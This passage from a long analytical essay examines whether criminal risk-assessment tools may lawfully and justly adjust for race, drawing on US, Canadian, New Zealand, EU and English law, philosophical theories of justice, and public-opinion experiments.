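The Court ruled that Buck's lawyer had been incompetent, so it did not decide whether a statistical tool may use race. But Roberts also wrote for the Court, in a passage quoted by the Death Penalty Information Center, that the law punishes people "for what they do, not who they are", and that punishment based on an immutable characteristic contradicts this principle. A tool that added points for being Black would treat race as evidence of dangerousness in every case, as Quijano did in Buck's.

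Purves and Davis's separate tracks could instead lower a Black defendant's score by giving his drug convictions less weight. A court would still see that two people with the same record got different scores because of their race. The county would also have to show that it needed race to make an accurate forecast, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues' model for Broward County did not need it.

Applied literally, Roberts's principle would exclude age and family background as well as race, much as Dancy's argument about choice does. But American courts still use tools that count such facts, and judges have not treated the principle as a general ban.

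### Using race to correct the data

Whether a correction triggers strict scrutiny may depend on when the designer uses race. A tool that discounts convictions only for Black defendants treats people with identical records differently. Yang and Dobbie's method for removing proxies for race uses race only while fitting the formula. A white defendant would get the same score as a Black defendant with the same record, so he would struggle to show that the court had treated him differently because of his race.

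He could still object that race helped to determine the weights. *Callais* describes letting race play "any part" in government decisions as a departure from the usual constitutional rule. The Supreme Court has not decided whether that rule covers a formula whose designers used race to stop other facts from acting as proxies for it. The method has a better chance of surviving a challenge than an open discount, but a county that adopted it would take a legal risk for a benefit that was small in New York City.

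### Setting different thresholds

Separate thresholds for each race are the most open to legal challenge. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, whose proposal Meyn summarises, would set them by comparing the harm that detention does to a community with the safety it brings. Huq expects this to make the rules more lenient for Black defendants near the low-risk end and to change little for the most dangerous. The proposal seriously attempts to account for victims as well as defendants. Huq, Hellman and Mayson all expected the courts to resist race-based thresholds, and the Supreme Court has become stricter since they wrote.

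Hellman thought the law left more room for separate tools, which use different facts to predict risk in each group, than for separate cut points. Purves and Davis likewise found separate tools easier to justify morally. But both designs require an official to look up the defendant's race before deciding how to treat him, which triggers strict scrutiny.

### Neutral changes made for racial reasons

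A county can usually change its risk-assessment tool lawfully if the change applies to everyone. It could stop counting petty convictions, raise the threshold for detention, or score all defendants as if they had jobs. Each change might help Black defendants most, but it would apply equally to a white defendant with the same record.

The county's motive could be a legal difficulty, because a challenger could argue under *Feeney* that it chose a neutral rule for its effect on racial groups. In 2023 a federal appeals court rejected a similar argument about a selective Virginia high school. The school had dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for the best pupils from each middle school, partly in the hope of admitting a more diverse class. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it. The Justice Department took a stricter position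 in a July 2025 memo, warning bodies that receive federal money not to choose neutral criteria as stand-ins for race.

A county's tool would be easier to defend in court if the county had reasons for it that would hold even if every defendant were of the same race. For example, petty convictions may be poor evidence of danger, and needless detention makes people lose their jobs. The same tool becomes easier to challenge if the minutes of the county's meetings show that officials tried several lists of inputs until they got the racial shares they wanted. Officials therefore have a legal incentive not to mention a motive that many people would consider honourable.

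### Could a race-conscious tool survive?

Meyn argues that the law could allow a "racial disparity cap", because judges defer to police, prosecutors and prison officials more than to universities or employers. A county would calculate the average risk score of each racial group. If a group's average were higher than the white average, the county would subtract the difference from each member's score. For example, if the averages were 5 for white defendants, 6 for Latino defendants and 7 for Black defendants, a score of 7.3 would stay the same for a white defendant but fall to 6.3 for a Latino defendant and 5.3 for a Black defendant.

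The cap ties the adjustment to a measured gap, whereas Humerick's "plus factor" had no fixed size. Meyn identifies public safety as the compelling interest. People who think the courts are racist are less willing to report crimes or testify, so the disparity makes crime harder to prevent. Federal appeals courts had accepted similar arguments about staffing. In *Wittmer v. Peters* (1996), one court allowed an Illinois prison boot camp to prefer a Black candidate for lieutenant, because 68 per cent of the inmates were Black and experts thought the programme would fail without Black officers in authority.

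On narrow tailoring, Meyn points to Milwaukee County, which replaced its risk tool with the PSA in 2015 and still had large disparities. The cap would match the size of the local gap, leave the judge free to depart from the score, and end once the averages were equal. It would not change white defendants' scores.

This argument was plausible in 2021 but is much weaker now. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023), the Court required such programmes to pass strict scrutiny, avoid using race as a stereotype or a negative, and eventually end. The cap's best feature is that it has a natural end, but it does badly on the other requirements.

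*Callais* says that before 2026 the Court had recognised only two compelling interests that could justify racial discrimination by a government: preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot, and remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. *Callais* added a third, compliance with the Voting Rights Act, narrowly read, which has nothing to do with bail or sentencing. Public confidence in the courts is not one of the three. The prison exception might still cover the boot camp case, but it does not cover a bail hearing.

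The cap also works by adding or subtracting a fixed number. The Court rejected that method in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), when it still allowed universities to consider race, by striking down a system that gave applicants from under-represented minorities an automatic 20 points. Meyn replies that a judge can depart from a risk score, whereas the points in *Gratz* often decided the outcome. That distinction helps only if judges depart from the score, and the more often they do, the less the cap achieves.

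Meyn's point about white defendants is partly persuasive, because a judge can release one defendant without detaining another, whereas a university with limited places must reject one applicant to admit another. Yet if scores of 6 or more count as high risk, the white man with 7.3 would be classed as high risk, but the Black man with the same record would not. Meyn accepts that a court might let the white man sue. The man would have to show only that the county had refused him a reduction because of his race, not that the cap had raised his score.

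The cap also assumes that discrimination explains any significant gap between the groups' average scores. Meyn counts both biased policing and deprivation caused by discrimination, so the cap combines correction with compensation. Its size may be a poor measure of either. Suppose a county has 100 Black defendants with an average score of 7, and police then begin arresting another 100 Black residents with short records, whose scores average 3. The group's average falls to 5 and the adjustment disappears, even though policing has become more aggressive.

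*Callais* would require much more exact evidence. A government that wants to use race to repair past discrimination must identify the particular discrimination, work out the extent of the injury and have a strong basis for thinking its remedy is necessary. The general effects of "societal discrimination" do not qualify. A county could perhaps meet this standard if a court had found that its police made illegal stops of Black residents during certain years. But the obvious remedy would be to remove the resulting arrests and convictions from the records of the people stopped, which the county could do without a racial formula.

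American law leaves more room for individual mitigation. The Harvard decision allows universities to consider an applicant's own account of how race has affected his life. By the same reasoning, a sentencing judge should be able to consider how discrimination shaped a particular defendant's choices, as the Ontario court did in *Morris*. The judge would have to base any reduction on that defendant's experience rather than give every Black defendant the same one.

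### What a defendant can demand

Most defendants who object to a score have no evidence of racial intent, so they look for other legal grounds. Eric Loomis relied on due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. Prosecutors in Wisconsin had linked him to a drive-by shooting, which he denied taking part in, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

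In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a risk score whose formula was a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could see the score and check the 21 questions and answers in his report, including one that listed 12 arrests. Loomis could correct a wrong number of arrests, but he could not find out how much each arrest had added to his score or argue that it had added too much.

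Loomis also objected that COMPAS describes groups, when he had a right to an individual sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered that a judge may consider the score if it is not the deciding factor, but that scores should not determine whether a person goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Any report containing a COMPAS score must also include written warnings to the judge that the formula is secret, that nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it may rate too many minority offenders as high risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring.

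The warning about minority offenders does not give the size of any error. A judge who ignores the warning may rely on an inflated score, but lowering the score only for Black defendants would be a decision based on race. The lawful response is to trust the score less for everyone, which does not correct an error that affects one group.

Loomis's remaining complaint was that COMPAS took account of his sex. *Beyond Intent* reports that the court held this made the tool more accurate. The court also found too little evidence that the sentencing judge had relied on his sex. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017. Federal courts apply a less strict test to distinctions by sex than to distinctions by race. A state can therefore more easily give women their own scale, which would have helped the women in Broward County, than give Black defendants one for the same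 reason. The moral argument from accuracy is the same in both cases, despite their different legal histories.

### Other countries' rules

Canada's Supreme Court reached a different answer on untested tools in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of violent or sexual offending, arguing that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners. By statute, the service must take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. The court held that the service had breached this duty because it had known about the concern for years and kept using the tools without investigating.

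In Ewert v. Canada, the Supreme Court of Canada did not find that the risk-assessment tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims for lack of evidence. But it told the Correctional Service of Canada that it must research the tools if it wanted to keep using them. Wisconsin had allowed courts to use an untested tool with a warning attached. The Canadian approach makes the institution that has the data responsible for the research, so a prisoner does not have to prove a bias that only the institution could measure.

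The wider problem continued after that duty was established. In 2022 Canada's Auditor General found that the prison service's way of assigning security levels put disproportionate numbers of Indigenous and Black prisoners in maximum security. The causes included a different tool, the Custody Rating Scale, and how often staff overrode it. Canadian law gives the service more freedom to respond than an American prison would have. The Charter of Rights expressly permits programmes meant to improve the position of groups disadvantaged because of race, and the rule behind *Gladue* specifically names Indigenous offenders.

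The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, restricts crime prediction regardless of its racial effect. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime when objective facts already link that person to it. Other tools that help law enforcement authorities estimate the risk of reoffending count as "high risk", as do some that help judges interpret facts and apply the law. These high-risk tools are lawful, but providers must check the training data for bias and design the tools so that people can oversee them.

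The Act also lets providers of high-risk systems process data about race when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. This exception exists because a designer cannot find a racial error without knowing anyone's race, but it does not authorise a separate threshold for each group. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for tools of this kind until as late as December 2027. A simple points table such as the PSA may fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI covers systems that infer how to produce their results, and people can apply a fixed table by hand.

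New Zealand's Department of Corrections openly included ethnicity among the inputs to RoC*RoI, a formula that estimates the risk of reconviction and reimprisonment. Tom Hemopo, a Māori former probation officer, took a complaint to the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates claims that the government has breached the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the British Crown. In an American court, the outcome would have depended on whether the department could justify a racial classification. In its 2005 report, the Tribunal also considered what the department owed Māori as a Treaty partner, and criticised officials for failing to consult Māori properly about the tool. The department has since removed ethnicity from the formula.

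## Who should decide when people disagree about justice

The Waitangi Tribunal's complaint about consultation also applies outside New Zealand. Designing a risk-assessment tool requires settling questions on which thoughtful people disagree, such as whether having attended a bad school should count in a defendant's favour. In the United States, developers and local officials usually settle these questions between them, and few voters know that either group has made a choice about justice.

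### Six designs for the same court

Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026), in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, ask how a system like COMPAS would look under six conceptions of justice from Western philosophy.

| Conception | What justice requires | What the system would do |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Whatever free exchange produces | Put a price on release and process the payment, much as money bail does |
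| Socialism | Goods go to those who need them | Assess what detention would do to the person's job, home and family |
| Fundamental rights | Equal basic liberties for all | State the grounds for detention and help people challenge them, if there is a system at all |
| Utilitarianism | The greatest total wellbeing | Weigh the harm of detention against the harm of release |
| Communitarianism | Respect for a community's own values | Apply that community's standards, for example through a sentencing circle |
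| Social justice | Marginalised groups can voice their needs and have them met | Let the affected groups decide what to measure and whether to use the system |

Only the utilitarian design is built around a forecast of reoffending. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka place COMPAS nearest to it, although COMPAS estimates the harm of release but not of detention. On the fundamental rights conception, the forecast itself is the problem, because a defendant who can dispute what the police accuse him of having done has no way to disprove a calculation about what he is likely to do.

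The table exaggerates the disagreement in places. Hardly any defender of free markets thinks a court should sell liberty to whoever can pay, and many would object to the state jailing someone it has not convicted. Most people also mix these conceptions of justice. But the comparison undermines the common defence that a plain forecast is neutral, because choosing to predict crime and not the damage that jail does is already a judgment about what matters.

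### What can we demand of people who disagree?

Public justification is the philosophical idea that when people disagree about justice, those who use power or pressure to make a moral demand should be able to justify it to everyone who is reasonable. Otherwise they are imposing their will, as they would be if they ordered others to keep the Sabbath. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* applies this idea to algorithms, arguing that when activists or officials call an algorithm biased, they are demanding that someone fix it, restrict it or compensate its victims.

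The paper counts a disagreement as reasonable only if both people have equally good evidence, take morality seriously, and still disagree after reasoning flawlessly. Someone who opposes a policy because of a factual mistake does not meet this standard. The requirement also does not cover every moral claim. Philosophers can argue freely in a seminar, and a chief executive can decide that her own company's algorithm is too biased to use.

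According to the paper, the usual accounts of algorithmic bias rest on two premises that people can reasonably reject. One is that inequality is bad in itself. Some philosophers care instead about how well the worst-off do, whether everyone has enough, or whether anyone used force or fraud. The other is that contributing to an unjust situation is always wrong. A family that sells its house before prices fall may add to racial segregation, yet many people would say it did nothing wrong.

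The main example is a program that screens diabetics for serious eye disease. Trained staff detect 90 per cent of cases. The program detects 97 per cent in one ethnic group and 100 per cent among everyone else, so it helps both groups but creates a gap between them. An egalitarian will see something wrong with that gap, while someone who thinks justice requires only good enough care may not. If the program detected only 89 per cent in the first group, those patients would get worse care than before, and people with very different theories of justice could agree that doctors should not use it on them.

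The paper therefore proposes a narrower account, in which an algorithm is biased against a group only if three conditions hold. The algorithm must be less accurate for that group. Its use must produce a result that is unjust even by the most permissive reasonable theory of justice. And it must be impossible to reasonably deny that the injustice happened because the algorithm's users neglected their responsibilities.

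The paper does not discuss sentencing, but the women of Broward County would have a good case under its account, because the county overstated their risk even though Northpointe sold a separate version for women. So would a Black defendant whose record contains proven false arrests, since even libertarians object to the state jailing people on false evidence. ProPublica's charge that COMPAS treated Black defendants unfairly is harder to sustain. In its data, COMPAS was slightly less accurate for Black defendants, classifying 64 per cent of them correctly compared with 67 per cent of white defendants, but people can reasonably dispute whether its unequal error rates were unjust. Demands for compensation would be weakest, because they depend on a contested view of what courts owe to disadvantaged people.

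### Leaving the scores alone is also a choice

The argument is weaker for courts than for banks or hospitals. Under the paper's approach, the least demanding theory prevails when reasonable theories conflict, so a bank could go on lending as before. But a court that follows an unadjusted score still interferes with the defendant. It may imprison him, and he can ask for a justification that no reasonable person could reject. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) make a similar point about institutions in general in *Proceed with Caution*, arguing that neutral rules have unequal effects in an unjust society and accepting that choosing not to intervene is also a decision.

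Unadjusted risk scores need a defence, but that doesn't make adjusted scores easier to defend. A white defendant who is denied a discount can also ask for a justification, and so can the victim of someone the court released. If detention most needs justifying, the need for justification favours a higher threshold for detaining anyone, though potential victims could reasonably object if the court raised it too far.

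### Weighing theories by their plausibility

In *Iudicium ex Machinae* (2020), Thomsen offers a method for people who must act without knowing which theory of justice is true. He defends, in principle, a computer program that would set sentences itself. Experts would write its rules from theories of just punishment rather than train it on past cases, because Thomsen thinks courts have often punished too harshly.

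Suppose a judge thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that only consequences matter, and a 45 per cent chance that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. A certain sentence is very slightly better than the alternative on the first view, but horrendous on the second. Thomsen thinks the judge should choose the alternative, because it loses little if the first view is true and avoids a grave wrong if the second is. The general rule is to value each option under each theory, multiply each value by the chance that the theory is true, and choose the option with the highest total.

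In another example, three theories have a 45, 30 and 25 per cent chance of being correct, and they recommend 30, 180 and 135 days in prison respectively. The weighted average is 0.45 × 30 + 0.30 × 180 + 0.25 × 135, or about 101 days. Thomsen warns that this average is too simple, because many theories treat a day too many as worse than a day too few.

The result is very sensitive to that difference. If a day too many and a day too few are equally bad, the sentence with the smallest expected error is 135 days. The average of 101 days is best only if the badness of an error grows with the square of its size. If a day too many is a quarter worse than a day too few, the best sentence drops to 30 days. The drop is this large because each extra day between 30 and 135 has a 45 per cent chance of being too much and a 55 per cent chance of being needed, which are close enough for a small change in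 how we weigh the two errors to tip the balance.

Someone must still choose these values and the probabilities. Supporters of compensation will think their theory more likely to be true than its opponents will. A theory can also gain influence by implying that its rivals' mistakes are horrendous. The method may help one conscientious judge, but it does not give a divided public an agreed set of weights.

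Judges sometimes soften harsh sentencing laws. Thomsen worries most that a sentencing program written while politicians compete to look tough would remove that restraint. He concludes that automated sentencing is desirable in theory but that perhaps we should not try it. However, elected politicians do not always make the system harsher. Kentucky's legislature recommended release for more defendants than judges had been releasing.

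### A duty of caution

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach would rely more on the person who reads the score. They accept that officials should treat like cases alike but deny that equal scores make two cases alike. In their mortgage example, a single mother has gaps in her career because she could not find affordable childcare, and a couple live in a district that lenders once refused to serve. A program may correctly assign these applicants the same credit risk as someone who suffered no such disadvantage. Removing race and sex from the program's data only makes the influence of injustice harder to see.

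On their account, an official is negligent if she decides how to treat someone based only on an algorithm's output, even if she happens to decide correctly. She should consider what other options she has, whether the decision would hurt this person more than someone else with the same score, and whether her own biases are affecting her. If she cannot tell how much injustice has disadvantaged the person, she should suspend judgement, look for more information and meanwhile give that person the benefit of the doubt.

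One objection is that such caution would bring institutions to a halt. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that efficiency matters much less than avoiding injustice on a massive scale. They add that an official can suspend judgement and still act, for instance by approving more loans while staying ready to change the policy.

A bail judge has less freedom to postpone a decision, because the defendant usually stays in jail while she does. Giving him the benefit of the doubt therefore has to mean releasing him. The duty also depends on a contested premise, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's claim that any plausible theory of justice must include principles for reducing past and present injustice.

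Judges may not use their discretion as Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach hope. In Virginia, Black defendants received longer sentences than white defendants with the same scores. A court could guard against this by requiring judges to explain in writing why they followed or rejected a score, and by publishing the results by race.

### Giving affected communities a say

The fundamental rights and social justice conceptions both let people subject to a tool help decide its rules, but they may divide power differently. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka describe the same problem in debates about gentrification, where one view gives everyone an equal voice and the other gives more voice to residents at risk of displacement. In criminal justice, the second view would give extra weight to the opinions of the groups that bear most of a tool's errors.

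People who have been through the courts can correct developers' mistakes, as Okidegbe argues. But a neighbourhood with many defendants also has many victims, and some people are both. Its residents may want very different risk thresholds, so community control does not remove disagreement. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka discuss a study of community-run food networks whose members struggled to reconcile sustainable food with prices everyone could afford, even though they had joined the same project.

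A community panel would be especially useful for questions such as what kind of help defendants would accept. It has a weaker claim to decide alone how much danger everyone else in the county should face. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka suggest that designers could learn from ordinary politics, in which people negotiate a working definition of a contested idea, vote on it, and write it into law.

### What the public thinks

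*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments on how 1,193 US residents judged such tools. In one, 598 people read about an algorithm that recommended job applicants for interview. In the other, 595 people read about an algorithm that scored defendants' risk of reoffending within two years and recommended whom to release on bail.

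The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the algorithm. Some read that it favoured historically marginalised groups, meaning it was more likely to recommend releasing their members than other people with similar charges and records. Others read that it favoured historically privileged groups or that it treated all groups equally. A control group learned nothing about how the algorithm treated different groups. Everyone then rated how fair and objective the algorithm was, and how much they trusted and supported it.

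| | Hiring | Bail |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated approach | Equal treatment | Equal treatment |
| Favouring marginalised groups, compared with favouring privileged groups | Rated better | No detectable difference |
| Politics and views on favouring marginalised groups | More liberal people gave it more trust and support | No detectable link |
| Race and views on favouring marginalised groups | No detectable link | White participants rated it lower than others did |

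People of every political leaning rated equal treatment favourably. For hiring, it scored 1.2 points higher on a fairness scale from 0 to 6 than favouring marginalised groups, which scored 0.9 points higher than favouring privileged groups. In the bail experiment, the division by race was modest. The type of algorithm had an effect size of 0.24 on fairness ratings, while the difference in that effect by race had an effect size of only 0.02.

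Lima and colleagues also tested whether learning about injustice would change people's minds. Some participants first read two paragraphs explaining that companies or courts had long discriminated against marginalised groups and that the effects continued. This had no detectable effect on their views of any of the algorithms. Asking people to think about whether hiring or bail decisions were fair, without giving them this history, made no detectable difference either.

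The researchers attribute some of the disagreement to different beliefs about who is marginalised. Liberals named more groups, and in the bail experiment white participants were less likely than others to name racial minorities. But 82 per cent of participants across both experiments named racial minorities, so many people seem to accept that a group has suffered injustice without wanting a bail algorithm to favour it.

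The experiments do not show that the public opposes correction. Participants were told that the defendants had similar records, but not whether police had inflated one group's records. Someone who opposes favouring a group might still accept a correction for inflated records. The sample was also two-thirds white and slightly liberal, and the researchers combined all other racial groups into one. Earlier research they cite found that people preferred bail algorithms with equal false positive rates, which is closer to ProPublica's position. Public opinion may depend heavily on whether people are asked about favouring a group or about making equal numbers of mistakes.

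### England's dispute over pre-sentence reports

In 2025, a guideline on pre-sentence reports caused a political dispute in England, although it was a much milder measure than a lower risk score. A pre-sentence report tells a court about an offender's circumstances, attitude to the crime and risk of harm. The law already required courts to obtain one before passing a community or prison sentence unless they thought it unnecessary. On 5 March the Sentencing Council, an independent body made up mostly of judges and magistrates, published the guideline, which listed groups for whom a report would "normally be considered necessary". These included pregnant offenders and people from ethnic, cultural or faith minorities.

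The opposition's justice spokesperson called this "two-tier" sentencing. Policy Exchange's *Two Tier Justice* (2025) objected that white or male offenders would not qualify unless they belonged to another group on the list. Shabana Mahmood, the Lord Chancellor and justice secretary, set out the government's case in a letter, *The Imposition of Community and Custodial Sentences Guideline* (2025). She accepted that sentencing outcomes differed by ethnicity and that the government had a duty to act. But nobody knew why they differed, so she considered the response a policy matter for politicians, who answer to Parliament and voters. She also argued that encouraging reports for one group but not another was unequal treatment and would damage confidence in the courts.

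Lord Justice William Davis, the Council's chairman, had already defended the list in *Imposition Guideline* (2025). He wrote that, for some types of offence, offenders from some ethnic minorities were more likely than white offenders to be sent straight to prison, and that better information might help reduce the gap. He also argued that ministers should not dictate how courts sentence offenders, because the state prosecutes them.

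In his reply to Mahmood, *The Imposition of community and custodial sentences guideline* (2025), Davis agreed that systemic problems were for the government, but said that a judge sentencing an individual must still try to avoid a difference in outcome based on ethnicity. He stressed that a pre-sentence report does not decide the sentence and often counts against the offender, for instance by showing that the offender does not understand the harm done. Judges could decline to order a report for someone on the guideline's list, or order one for someone not on it.

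The Council refused to revise the guideline but paused it while Parliament considered the matter. Ministers introduced a bill on 1 April, and it became law on 19 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Act 2025* (2025). The Act stops guidelines on pre-sentence reports from singling out offenders by personal characteristics such as race, religion or cultural background. Judges can still order a report in any case, and the government's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill fact sheet* explains that the Council can still advise them to consider an offender's personal circumstances.

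Lord Marks replied in the House of Lords that England had a two-tier system before the guideline, because courts were already far more likely to imprison minority defendants (Parallel Parliament, *Sentencing Council Guidelines Debate*, 2025). The charity Working Chance warned in *A step backward* (2025) that the Act would leave courts less informed about the people they sentence.

Davis was right that ordering a report is different from shortening a sentence. But the Council hoped that reports would narrow the ethnic gap, and they can do that only by changing some sentences. Those changes are easy to defend if the reports correct judges' mistaken assumptions about minority offenders. Nobody knew what caused the gap, though, so nobody could show that the reports would correct such assumptions. A white offender whose life the judge understood equally badly would have had just as good a claim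 to a report.

Mahmood's appeal to accountability was strong, but the Council had consulted the public, and only eight of the 150 responses objected to including minorities. A minister in the previous government had also welcomed the fuller guidance on reports. However, the consultation draft described reports only as potentially "particularly important" for the listed groups, and the Council strengthened this to "normally" necessary afterwards.

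Both sides wanted courts to use more reports. If the Probation Service could write one for everyone facing a community or prison sentence, the Council would not need a list, and no court would have to consider an offender's ethnicity when deciding whether to order one. Mahmood promised to give the service more capacity and ordered a review of why sentences differ, but the Act provides for neither.
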